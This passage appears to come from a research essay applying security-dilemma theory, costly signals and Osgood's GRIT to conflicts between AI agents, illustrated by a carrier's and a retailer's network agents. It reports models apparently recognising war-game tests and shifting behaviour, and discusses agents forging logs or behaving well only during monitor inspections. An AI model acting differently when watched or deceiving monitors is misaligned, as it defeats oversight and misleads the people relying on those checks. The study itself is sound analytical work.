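This could distort the bottom row of the crossed design. A firm target deters an expansionist partly by lowering its chance of success. A model that gives less weight to success when it suspects a test may therefore look harder to deter than it would be in use. The attack rate could also fall so low that firmness could hardly reduce it further. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average willingness dropped from 27 to almost zero.

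Cobben and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning of ten models in their benchmark for signs that they had recognised the test and adapted to it. It found such signs in only 0.34% of cases. That is reassuring, but a model can react to a test without writing about it. Chupilkin recommends comparing trials that announce the test with trials that make it less obvious.

### Referees and menus

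In many war games, a language model also acts as referee and decides what each move achieves. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how consistent such referees are by having two models rule twice on 378 actions from nine games, with the dice rolls held fixed. The second ruling changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the referee started from a rulebook's number and could adjust it, and 14% to 16% when it judged freely. Changed outcomes can cancel out in the totals. A panel of four models overturned 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions changed by only eight.

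Random errors by a referee make real effects look smaller. If two rulings disagree 15% of the time and the errors are equally likely in both directions, a true gap of 30 points will appear to be about 25. Consistent errors are more dangerous because they can create false effects. For example, a referee that always describes revoked passwords as a hostile act could create an apparent spiral between agents that would otherwise have stayed calm. Epstein's experiment can't detect such errors because it measured how much rulings varied, not which were right. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by using fixed rules to decide the consequences and showing agents a plain log of events.

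Matlin objects to open-ended war games more broadly, because a model's words determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the game. Matlin lists five ways such games fail: decision laundering, opaque refereeing, role collapse, escalation introduced by the referee, and a failure of strategic imagination. Matlin argues that no such game should inform military planning or crisis policy without a safety case, a documented argument for its safety that outsiders can audit, and would use these games to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions.

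The crossed design fits that narrower use because its purpose is to learn about the agents. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that language models are poor substitutes for human players, who forget things, bear grudges and treat survival as the real goal. That is a serious problem for predicting what a government would do, but not for learning how the carrier's agent will respond to a scan.

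A fixed menu of moves removes the need for a referee's judgement, but it can leave out the moves that would have prevented a war. Jensen and colleagues note that their nuclear benchmark had no options for private signals, conditional negotiation or requests for more information. A frightened agent that can only attack or wait may attack when it would have asked a question if the menu had allowed it. A menu for testing spirals should at least let agents ask for an explanation and offer one.

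### Testing the reasons that agents give

An agent's written reasoning may have little to do with its choice, so researchers should test whether its choice changes with the danger it faces. They could give the agent a report, from a source it has reason to trust, that puts the chance of the other side attacking at 20% in some games and 80% in others. In the stag hunt, an agent that acts on fear should hold back at 20% and attack at 80%. In chicken, an expansionist agent that firmness can deter should attack at 20% and hold back at 80%. If an agent calls its attacks precautionary but attacks just as often at 20% as at 80%, the reported danger did not cause them.

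## How can a peaceful agent prove that it is peaceful?

An agent that has frightened its neighbour can say that it means no harm, but an expansionist preparing an attack would say the same. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that threats have the same weakness, because bluffers would copy any statement that worked.

Messages still help sometimes. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which messages almost always prevent an arms race, and Chupilkin's agents went to war less often when they could send messages. Slantchev adds that a speaker with a reputation to protect may be more believable. But an agent under real suspicion usually needs a costly signal, an act that a security-seeker can accept but that would require an expansionist to give up too much. A gesture can require a large sacrifice from a peaceful agent and still prove nothing if an expansionist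 could make it just as easily.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A government sinks costs when it pays up front whatever happens later, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public pledge that voters will punish it for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon noted that real leaders don't always follow this logic.

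Slantchev argues that military moves have two effects at once. The money spent on mobilising is gone whatever happens, and the troops improve the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down. When he put both effects into one model, bluffing became possible again. Disarmament plausibly also has a sunk cost, the scrapped weapons, but it makes a later attack less likely to succeed.

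Fearon and Slantchev were mainly concerned with showing resolve. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that showing peaceful intentions is harder, because a peaceful government can seldom bind itself without giving something up. A leader who publicly threatens war and means it never suffers the penalty for backing down, but one who publicly promises peace may face no penalty for breaking that promise, since voters are more likely to punish concessions than toughness. A general commitment to pacifism would bind the leader more tightly, but it would also hamper the country against third parties. Most reassuring acts, such as cutting forces or passing up an easy chance to expand, therefore require even an honest government to give something up.

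### A first step of the right size

Andrew Kydd's 2000 reassurance game shows how large such an act has to be. The game has two rounds, so a player can use the first to decide whether to trust the other player in the second.

Take the stag hunt payoffs of Acemoglu and Wolitzky with l = 1 and g = 0.5, for which a single round of peace requires mistrust of no more than one third. Suppose that both rounds count equally and that expansionists always attack. The first round then reveals each player's type. A security-seeker's total payoffs are:

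| First move | Neighbour is a security-seeker | Neighbour is an expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Attack | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A security-seeker that attacks first earns nothing in the second round, because its neighbour now takes it for an expansionist and attacks. If μ is its mistrust, holding back is at least as good when

2(1 − μ) − μ ≥ 0.5(1 − μ),

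which gives μ ≤ 60%. The prospect of a second peaceful round makes a security-seeker willing to take almost twice the risk.

A cleverer expansionist might stay peaceful in the first round to win trust, then attack in the second. Suppose it earns 1 by attacking a peaceful neighbour and 0.5 from mutual peace, and otherwise has the same payoffs as a security-seeker. Let s be the ratio of the first round's stakes to the second's. The table shows average total payoffs when mistrust is 60% and a peaceful first move wins the neighbour's trust.

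| First-round stakes (s) | Security-seeker holds back | Security-seeker attacks | Expansionist holds back | Expansionist attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.80 |

At s = 0.1, the first step risks so little that an expansionist would willingly open peacefully. If every expansionist did, a peaceful opening would not distinguish them from security-seekers, and mistrust would still be 60% when the larger stakes arrived. At s = 2, nobody opens peacefully, because even a security-seeker finds the risk too great. At s = 0.75, only security-seekers open peacefully, so one peaceful move proves that an agent is a security-seeker.

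If r is the odds that the neighbour is an expansionist, μ/(1 − μ), then the first step separates the two types when

1/(r + 0.5) ≤ s ≤ 1/(r − 0.5).

| Mistrust | Smallest step that expansionists won't imitate | Largest step that security-seekers will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% of later stakes | 200% |
| 60% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 22% | 29% |
| 90% | 10.5% | 11.8% |

At 60% mistrust, equal rounds are just within the range, so the 60% limit survives even when expansionists are free to imitate.

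Security-seekers and expansionists lose the same amount if they hold back and the other side attacks, but only an expansionist also gives up a gain by not attacking. A security-seeker is therefore always slightly more willing to take the risk. From this, Kydd concluded that there is always some step by which security-seekers can reassure each other, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

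That conclusion is hard to act on, because few agents could judge the value of a concession precisely enough. At 90% mistrust, a step worth 10% of the later stakes is too small to be convincing, and a step worth 12% is too dangerous to take. The conclusion also assumes that an expansionist has as much to lose as a security-seeker. If an expansionist had such good backups that it lost nothing when attacked, it would imitate any first step worth less than twice the later stakes. Security-seekers would take a step that large only if their mistrust was 50% or lower.

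### What people do in the reassurance game

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's game on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. The researchers paired players at random and gave each the payoffs of either a security-seeker or an expansionist. Players knew their own type and the chance that the other player was a security-seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes varied from 0.2 to 2 times the second-round stakes. Between rounds, players earned 50 cents for correctly guessing the other's type.

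The results went in the direction the theory predicted. Expansionists became much less willing to open peacefully as soon as the stakes rose above the lowest level, while security-seekers' willingness changed little until the stakes were fairly high. Security-seekers made fewer than 60% of the peaceful openings at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of security-seekers were most likely to reach peace in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

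But peace was much rarer than the theory predicted. When the chance of meeting a security-seeker was one third, 60% to 80% of security-seeking pairs failed to reach peace in the second round even at intermediate stakes. In the model, every such pair succeeds when the stakes are 0.8 or 1. The payoffs allowed a fairly wide range of first steps, so the failures did not come from a need for extreme precision. Players took fewer risks than was optimal under the model and learned less from a peaceful opening than they could have. Yoder and Haynes conclude that costly signals ease the security dilemma without removing it, and that offensive realists' pessimism may describe how people behave even though it doesn't follow from the realists' assumptions.

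### Osgood's plan

Decades before Kydd, the psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a practical way to build trust through small steps. He called it GRIT, for Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction, and set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). The rules, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprints, amount to this procedure:

1. Prepare concessions in several fields, such as science, trade and law as well as weapons, so that the opponent can't predict the next one.
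2. Announce each concession publicly before making it, describe it as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invite the opponent to reply in some form.
3. Make the concession without waiting for a promise in return.
4. Continue for a considerable time, even if the opponent does nothing or tension rises elsewhere.
5. Take larger risks as the opponent reciprocates.

Osgood also insisted that the intention be sincere, because allies and enemies would soon notice if it wasn't. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country, but large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. Kydd's game leads to a similar conclusion about the size of the first step.

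*Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) compares GRIT with two other ways of starting arms control without a treaty, and illustrates each with the example of a government taking nuclear warheads off its missiles.

| | GRIT | Tit-for-tat | Conditional reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | Remove 50 warheads, say that more will follow, and invite similar steps | Remove 50 warheads and report it without asking for anything | Offer to remove 100 warheads if the other side does the same |
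| If the other side does nothing | Take further steps | Wait | Withdraw the offer |
| If the other side takes advantage | Probably retaliate, but less quickly | Retaliate | Retaliate |

Persistence helps when the other side is slow or divided. Bunn and Holloway cite statistical studies in which GRIT did much better than tit-for-tat, apparently because a single gesture, made without requesting a reply, did not overcome bureaucratic inertia. But if an expansionist can imitate each step without sacrificing anything, twenty steps are no better evidence of peaceful intent than one. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear arms control, notes a related objection from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, that GRIT cannot ensure that a partner who kept its word on small matters will still keep it as the stakes rise and cheating becomes more tempting.

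The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested GRIT in the laboratory. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of four programmed strategies. The GRIT strategy began with a general statement of intent, announced its choices, and sometimes retaliated when the other player exploited it. The second strategy used announcements to deceive, the third played tit-for-tat without announcements, and the fourth cooperated half the time.

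Both groups and individuals cooperated more with GRIT than with any of the other strategies. This advantage disappeared by the end of the last ten rounds, in which all four strategies cooperated constantly without announcing it. Steady cooperation eventually worked as well as GRIT had, but it took longer.

The failure of the deceptive strategy suggests that announcements worked only when the player followed through on them. The experiment can't show whether GRIT did better than tit-for-tat because it took the first risk or just because it made announcements. It also measured how much the players cooperated, not whether they could identify an expansionist. A programmed strategy has nothing to lose, so it can be more patient than a government or an AI agent.

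### The Cold War record

Supporters of GRIT most often cite President John F. Kennedy's speech at American University in June 1963. Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline between their capitals within ten days of the speech, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed that year. The Belfer Center piece also lists later reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of nuclear material.

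The speech is weaker evidence for GRIT than its admirers suggest. Bunn and Holloway point out that Kennedy's halt depended on Soviet restraint, so it was closer to conditional reciprocity. It is also unclear how much he was following Osgood. The Belfer Center piece describes Kennedy as familiar with the book, and Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers, sent by a member of the public. But McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later said that he himself had heard of GRIT only recently and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The halt also gave up little, because both countries could keep testing underground. Both leaders had just come close to nuclear war over Cuba and may have needed little proof that the other wanted to avoid one.

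The thaw soon slowed. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied it at the time, thought it had gone further than the US government wanted. The Soviet Union had begun making its own offers, West Germany objected, and an election was approaching.

Khrushchev's earlier troop cuts show how even a very large gesture can fail to reassure an adversary. Between 1953 and 1961 he reduced the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration replied that economic need had forced the cuts on him and that troops mattered little in the nuclear age. Khrushchev also undermined the gesture by boasting about his missiles and predicting that capitalism would be buried. He dropped the last round of cuts in 1961, during the Berlin crisis. The American response may have been a mistake, but its reasoning was sound. An expansionist state that needed workers for its farms and factories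 would also have cut its army, so the cuts were only weak evidence that the Soviet Union was peaceful.

Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement at the United Nations in December 1988 was harder to dismiss. He promised to cut 500,000 troops within two years without asking for anything in return, and to withdraw many of them from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. An expansionist planning to threaten Western Europe would have needed those forces where they were. Economic pressure could also help explain the cuts, but the choice to withdraw troops from those countries was evidence of Soviet intentions that the number of troops alone did not provide. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev reciprocated.

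Persistence did work in one case. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov pledged not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. Gorbachev maintained a halt on testing them and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration responded with a test in 1985, but a year later Congress cut off funds for further tests against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet halt continued.

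Overall, Bunn and Holloway judge that conditional reciprocity worked best during the Cold War. But governments make conditional offers mainly when they already expect the other side to accept, so these offers may succeed more often without being better at overcoming deep mistrust.

### When reassurance leaves the sender exposed

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, objects that a gesture large enough to reveal peaceful motives will often leave a state vulnerable to attack. In Slantchev's model, for example, a side's chance of winning is its share of all the forces if neither attack nor defence has an advantage. Two equal armies each have a 50% chance. If one government scraps half of its army, its chance of winning a war it starts falls to 33%, which should reassure its neighbour, but its chance of surviving a war the neighbour starts also falls to 33%.

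A government could show that it is peaceful without weakening its defences by scrapping only weapons that are useless for defence. Scholars who followed Jervis expected reassurance to be easiest when offensive and defensive weapons look different and defence has the advantage. Montgomery argues that this advantage makes reassurance harder. When defence works better, expansionists also build mostly defences, so having them proves little, and a state must make a much bigger concession to show that it is different. He finds that a state can reveal its motives safely only when the two sorts of weapon look different and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. He illustrates his argument with the naval race between Britain and Germany, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms policies.

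The objection is strong against a single dramatic gesture but weaker against a sequence of steps, because a state can limit its risk at each step. Osgood seems to have accepted part of the objection. Bidgood notes that when Osgood restated his rules in 1980, he put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator in case the other side cheated.

Yoder identifies two further obstacles. First, a rising power has reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it wants, because bad behaviour might provoke stronger states to stop its rise. American observers in the early 2000s could not tell whether China's cooperation reflected its aims or only its relative weakness. Second, a signal may concern the wrong issue, since a state can be generous on matters it cares little about and hostile on the one its neighbour worries about.

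### What could an AI agent offer?

AI agents could use some signals that governments lack. Suppose the carrier's network agent, after several unexplained scans, estimates a 60% chance that the retailer's agent is an expansionist seeking the carrier's customer records. The retailer's agent is actually trying only to protect its own network.

The simplest offer is to give up the ability to do harm. The retailer could ask the carrier to cancel every password that opens the customer database. An expansionist would lose the access it wanted, while a security-seeker would lose only the chance to look for intruders there. This is much closer to Montgomery's safe case than most disarmament is, because the retailer's own defences stay just as strong. It is also hard to fake, since the carrier cancels the passwords on its own machines. If the retailer instead removed the scanning tools from its agent,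 the carrier would have to trust that no second agent still had them and that nobody would put them back later.

The retailer could instead disclose its agent's logs or code. Logs of the odd traffic that prompted the first scan would give the carrier the explanation it lacks. They would also reveal weak points in the retailer's network, so even an honest company might hesitate to share them. An expansionist could edit the logs, or create odd traffic as an excuse. Suppose 90% of security-seekers would share convincing logs and 30% of expansionists could forge them. Of 100 agents, 36 security-seekers and 18 expansionists would then produce convincing logs, and the carrier's mistrust would fall from 60% to 33%, just low enough for peace in a single round. If forgery were any easier, the logs would not be enough. Records that both companies keep separately are harder to forge, because each can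 check the other's copy.

Disclosing code would reveal less, since nobody can read an agent's goals from its files. The instructions its owner wrote are readable, but the carrier would need proof that the agent is running on those instructions and not others. An outside auditor with access to the retailer's machines could check this at random times.

A third-party monitor can also examine secrets that neither company wants to show the other. Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of catching an expansionist at each inspection and never wrongly accuses a security-seeker. One clean inspection would lower the carrier's mistrust from 60% to 43%, and a second would lower it to 27%, provided the inspections fail independently. If an expansionist can recognise an inspection and behave well during it, a hundred clean reports would lower mistrust little more than one would. The monitor should therefore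 watch the agent at work without announcing when it will do so.

Inspection burdens honest parties too. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete nuclear test ban because of a dispute over inspections on each other's territory. Satellites were easier to accept because they observed from outside, and neither superpower interfered with the other's. The carrier can likewise monitor its own end of the connection without anyone's permission.

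Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, writes that institutions may influence states by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. A shared monitoring scheme for AI agents could do either. Joining it would be a weak signal if expansionists could join without changing their behaviour. For this reason, Yoder puts more weight on contributing to an institution than on being a member.

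Companies can also commit to not stealing by leaving a deposit with a third party, which they forfeit if their agent steals. Governments can seldom do this. Suppose the records are worth 100 to an expansionist and the monitor catches half of all thefts. A deposit above 200 would make theft unprofitable. If the monitor wrongly reports a theft 1% of the time, an honest company with a deposit of 200 loses an average of 2. At 10%, it loses an average of 20, and honest companies may refuse to take part. A deposit therefore costs an honest company little only when monitoring is accurate. It also requires someone to hold the money and enforce the rules, which two advanced agents without owners might not have.

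An agent might instead commit itself through its own program, for example by running code that makes it unable to attack. Its partner would have to verify that this code controls the agent and that no one can replace it. A commitment never to fight back would be even riskier, because a partner that expects no resistance might attack, as in Cobben and colleagues' games of chicken.

Upgrades create the same problem as a rising power. At 60% mistrust, a first step worth 75% of the later stakes is enough to separate peaceful agents from expansionist ones. If the retailer is about to install a stronger agent that will double the later stakes, the same step is worth only 37.5% of them, and an expansionist would take it too and wait for the upgrade. Limits that the carrier enforces on its own machines would help more than a record of good behaviour, because they apply to whichever version the retailer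 runs next.

### Testing costly signals between agents

Chupilkin's agents could talk, but they had nothing they could give up to prove they were peaceful. Researchers could study costly signals directly by having language models play the game that Yoder and Haynes used, with each agent's type set by its payoffs. Testing six sizes of first-round stakes at three levels of trust would make 18 conditions, and running 80 games in each would take 1,440 games.

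If models respond to costly signals, pairs of security-seekers should reach peace most often at intermediate stakes, and each agent's confidence that the other is peaceful should rise more when the other risks more by opening peacefully. A model that opens peacefully out of habit would do so at every level of stakes, whether it had a security-seeker's payoffs or an expansionist's, so a partner could not infer from the opening which payoffs it had.

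## Should an agent risk looking weak or looking threatening?

Costly signals take time, and an agent that has just detected a scan may have to reply before it knows what kind of neighbour it has. It can't fully guard against both provoking a security-seeker and encouraging an expansionist, but it can compare how much it would lose from each mistake.

### The break-even point

Let S be the loss from needless firmness towards a security-seeker and D the loss from needless softness towards an expansionist, each measured against the right reply. If p is the chance that the other agent is an expansionist, firmness loses (1 − p)S on average and softness loses pD. Firmness is therefore better when

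p > S / (S + D).

The break-even point is 20% when S = 10 and D = 40, and 80% when the figures are reversed. Two agents that both see a 50% chance that the other side is expansionist can therefore be right to respond in opposite ways. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's limit on mistrust is the same rule, with S equal to 1 − g and D equal to l.

Neither loss is fixed. The carrier's network agent might face any of these situations:

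| What the carrier's agent is protecting, and how | S | D | Be firm above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records, by revoking passwords and scanning back | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| A public price list, by the same means | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Customer records, by a ten-minute block | 1 | 40 | 2% |
| Customer records, when each password opens only a tenth of them | 10 | 4 | 71% |

The price list is worth little, so its theft would hardly matter, and a short block used by mistake is easy to reverse. In the last row, the carrier could survive a theft and respond afterwards. Jervis made the same point about Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable government, so it could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolutions would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states before trouble reached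 its borders.

D also depends on what the other side infers from a concession. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, giving in to an illegitimate demand sets a wider precedent than giving in to a legitimate one, and conceding to a strong state is riskier because that state is more likely to credit its own threats for the concession. According to the same notes, some aggressors do not know that they are aggressors, and appeasing them may be safer. An AI agent that shuts down another company's program just to finish its task could be one of these. It would have no reason to read a mild reply as surrender, and it might mistake a harsh reply for an unprovoked attack.

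People who focus on one loss tend to underestimate the other. Jervis observed in *Deterrence and Perception* that a leader preoccupied with what a compromise would give up tends to decide that standing firm carries little risk of war, while a leader preoccupied with war comes to think that retreat would sacrifice little. Suppose a developer worried about theft sets S at 2 when it is really 10. The break-even point falls from 20% to about 5%, so at a 10% chance of facing an expansionist, the agent will choose firmness, which loses 9 on average, over softness, which loses 4. Developers could reduce this error by having different people estimate the two losses.

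### The case for each lean

The case for firmness rests partly on reputation. Jervis reasoned that a state known for standing firm can avoid some confrontations without hurting its image, while a state known for weakness has to run an obvious risk or fight a damaging conflict to change anyone's mind. But he warned that these claims were plausible but lacked evidence. In Payne's nuclear crises, opponents exploited GPT-5.2's restraint, which is at least consistent with Jervis's reasoning.

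Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. If that held for AI agents, an agent could seldom rely on its neighbours' restraint. But the theory is about great powers, and the retailer and the carrier have a contract that a court can enforce.

One argument for softness is that expansionists may be rare. If only 2% of a company's trading partners would steal from it, firmness towards an unexplained scan makes sense only when D is more than 49 times S. Mistaken firmness is also hard to undo. Jervis argued that a false image of another state as an aggressor may last until the situation is out of control, though people who hold such an image often assume that the other state could easily prove them wrong.

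An agent guarding an ordinary company network can be soft about some actions and firm about others. Softness seems like the better default when the possible harm is recoverable, and firmness when it is permanent. The carrier's agent can then tolerate a scan but always refuse to let anyone copy the customer database.

### When a middle policy is worth having

Suppose a third policy loses a against a security-seeker and b against an expansionist. It beats both pure firmness and pure softness over some range of p whenever

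a/S + b/D < 1.

With S = 10 and D = 40, a policy that loses 2 against a security-seeker and 10 against an expansionist passes easily, because 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. Its average losses compare as follows:

| Chance of an expansionist | Firm | Soft | Middle policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| 35% | 6.5 | 14.0 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 24.0 | 6.8 |

The middle policy is best between about 6% and 44%, and it also limits the loss from a wrong estimate. An agent that thinks the chance is 15% when it is really 35% will choose softness over firmness and lose 14, but with the middle policy it loses only 4.8. Jervis thought that leaders needed this margin for error because perceptions are rarely accurate enough for a policy that fails badly when others act unexpectedly.

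### Defence that cannot attack

The carrier can repair its software, keep backups and limit what each password gives access to, none of which threatens a security-seeker. Glaser (1992) notes in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that a purely defensive strategy has most of the features of a cooperative policy, even when a state adopts it alone.

Defence makes theft harder for an expansionist but doesn't punish attempts, so an intruder that risks only a rejected password will keep trying. Jervis listed other reasons why a peaceful state may want offensive weapons. Defence may be too expensive, the state may need to retake lost ground, or the enemy may refuse to make peace until the fighting reaches its own territory. The carrier faces something like the need to retake lost ground, because no defence will bring back stolen records, though a court might order the retailer to delete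 them.

Expansionists build defences too. Jervis quotes Germany's foreign minister saying in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would "begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies", because France could no longer come to their aid. If the retailer's agent suddenly hardens its network, the carrier can't rule out that the agent is preparing to attack without fear of retaliation.

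Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, the policy worked against one type and then failed against the other. Japan accepted a navy three fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each country could defend its home waters but could not easily attack the other's. This suited two countries that mainly wanted security, but it could not contain Japan once Japan set out to take Malaya and the Dutch East Indies.

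### Stated limits joined with reassurance

Jervis suggested in 1976 that a state unsure which model applies should design its policy for that uncertainty. Glaser reached similar policies through different reasoning. The spiral model assumes an adversary that is insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model assumes one that is greedy but secure. Glaser argued that an adversary can be both greedy and insecure, in which case threats restrain its greed but increase its fear, while concessions reduce its fear but encourage its greed. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) still gives deterrence as the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state, but has no such simple answer for an insecure one.

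For the two network agents, a combined policy could be a short message saying that the carrier will cut the connection if anyone copies customer records, but will not retaliate for scans of the shared gateway. A security-seeker can then check for intruders without fear of retaliation, and has no reason to copy the records. An expansionist has been warned that copying them would lose it the connection, although it can still do anything short of that.

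An agent has to signal its limits bluntly. In early 1965, the US official John McNaughton opposed sending Marines to Vietnam because their tanks would suggest that the Americans meant to stay. He preferred an airborne brigade without heavy equipment, to show Hanoi that the United States would leave if there was a settlement. Jervis used this as an example of a signal too subtle to overcome the other side's preconceptions. An agent makes the same mistake if it conveys its limits through small changes in how quickly it answers requests.

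Glaser also pointed out that a policy can strengthen either the moderates or the hard-liners inside the other state. The same can happen among the people who decide how the retailer's agent behaves. If the carrier cuts the connection over a routine scan, an engineer at the retailer who wanted a more aggressive agent will find it easier to argue for one.

This mixture is not always best. Glaser accepted that a state should sometimes compete even when cooperation would improve relations, because the military benefits of competing are larger. In an extreme case, the adversary's misperceptions may make war unavoidable, and the state should then prepare to fight.

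### Proportionate and conditional replies

Tit-for-tat is the simplest conditional policy, but misinterpretation easily upsets it, as work by Downs, Rocke and Siverson that Glaser cites discusses. If two agents play tit-for-tat and one mistakes a peaceful act for an attack, it punishes the other, which punishes it back in the next round. They then take turns punishing each other until another error interrupts them.

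Smaller replies help prevent escalation. Suppose each agent answers with a fraction r of the harm it thinks it has suffered, and overestimates that harm by a factor m. The exchange dies out only if r × m is below 1. If agents overestimate harm by half (m = 1.5), each reply is 50% larger than the last when r = 1, and 25% smaller when r = 0.5.

A half-sized reply may be too small to deter an expansionist. If the expansionist gained 10 from a theft and the reply takes away 5, it still gains 5. The carrier can avoid this problem by withdrawing something valuable instead of striking back. Suspending the retailer's delivery data could hurt a thief more than a counter-scan would, without looking like an attack, and the carrier can restore the data as soon as it gets an explanation. Glaser notes that when the two sides move in turn, tit-for-tat can end an arms race even with an adversary that has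 prisoner's dilemma preferences.

### Training an agent to reply conditionally

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried to train this behaviour into language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They used three two-player games: a repeated prisoner's dilemma with disguised labels, a negotiation over items, and Trust-and-Split, in which players exchange messages before dividing coins that they value differently.

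Several open models tended to cooperate at first. They became greedy in all three games after Piche and colleagues trained them with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded each model only for its own score. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that did not go through this training, was so cooperative when given little time to reason that the greedy agents exploited it.

Their remedy adapts a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average choice would have. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment reinforces it according to

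A₁ + w × H × A₂,

where A₂ is the other player's advantage from the same action, H is the sum of the agent's own recent advantages, with the latest counting most, and w is a weight. Suppose w is 0.5 and a generous offer loses the agent 1 but gains its partner 3. If the agent has been doing well (H = 2), the offer scores −1 + 3 = 2, so training encourages it. If the agent has been doing badly (H = −2), the offer scores −1 − 3 = −4, and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous to partners that treat it well and to stop when they don't.

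The trained agents earned more together than the greedy ones. When Piche and colleagues froze a trained agent and let a greedy learner train against it, the learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) also aims for agents that cooperate and resist exploitation. It builds on work by Lerer and Peysakhovich, whose agents learned a cooperative and an uncooperative way of playing and switched between them depending on the partner.

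These results are encouraging about dealing with expansionists but are much weaker evidence about dealing with frightened security-seekers. In Trust-and-Split, both players see each other's proposals and the value of the coins before the next round, so a generous proposal can't be mistaken for a greedy one. The carrier's agent, however, sees only a scan. An agent that withdraws cooperation at the first sign of bad treatment could start a spiral if it has misread what happened. Adding false signals to the games would test for this.

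### Asking a person

A second opinion is most useful when p is close to the break-even point, because that is where the agent loses the most by guessing. Suppose pausing to ask an engineer loses 3 and the engineer always identifies the other agent's type. With S = 10 and D = 40, asking is the best choice when p, the chance that the other agent is expansionist, is between 7.5% and 70%. If the engineer is right only 80% of the time, the range narrows to 15% to 31%.

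An engineer may interpret the same log no better than the agent does, but can do things the agent can't, such as calling the retailer and asking someone there to explain the scan. A security-seeker's owner will usually be glad to explain. An expansionist's owner may lie, but then a named person has lied to a business partner, which could matter in court.

The pause helps an expansionist if the database stays open during it. The agent should therefore block any copying of the records, which can't be undone, but let ordinary orders through. An expansionist could also send hundreds of ambiguous scans until the engineer starts approving them without checking them. The delay may also look like a lack of will, as Grey's wait for his Cabinet might have.

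### What one designer's sum leaves out

The break-even rule treats each encounter as a single agent facing a stranger. A popular agent will often face copies of itself.

Suppose a developer's agents are all security-seekers and half of their encounters are with one another. Of the outside agents they meet, 30% are expansionists. Against outside agents, firmness loses 7 on average and softness loses 12, so a developer who considers only those encounters chooses firmness. But two firm copies provoke each other. Suppose each then loses 25, while two soft copies lose nothing. Across all encounters, firmness loses an average of 12.5 + 3.5 = 16 and softness only 6, so softness is the better choice.

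Softness also changes the population an agent faces. When 5% of that population are expansionists, softness loses 2 and firmness loses 9.5. But if agents become known for never resisting, expansionists seek them out, and when the share of expansionists reaches 30%, softness loses 12. Agents can prevent this by resisting often enough that attacking them isn't worthwhile, even if they don't resist every time. It makes sense to concentrate that resistance on acts that security-seekers rarely commit, such as copying records.

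Developers also have a reason to make their agents tougher than their customers are. Baliga and Sjöström found that in the game of chicken, a player gains by handing decisions to an agent that minds conflict less. Suppose two developers each lose 6 if both release moderate agents. If only one releases a tough agent, it loses 4 and its rival loses 11. If both do, each loses 9. Each developer does better with a tough agent whatever the other releases, so both release one and lose 9 instead of 6. Each can then justify its choice by pointing to the other's agent.

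Toughness can also hurt the player who has it. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a player that values its territory more may become more willing to give up part of it to avoid losing everything, which encourages the other player to challenge it. If a developer trains an agent to value the customer records above all else, the agent might hand over some of them to save the rest.
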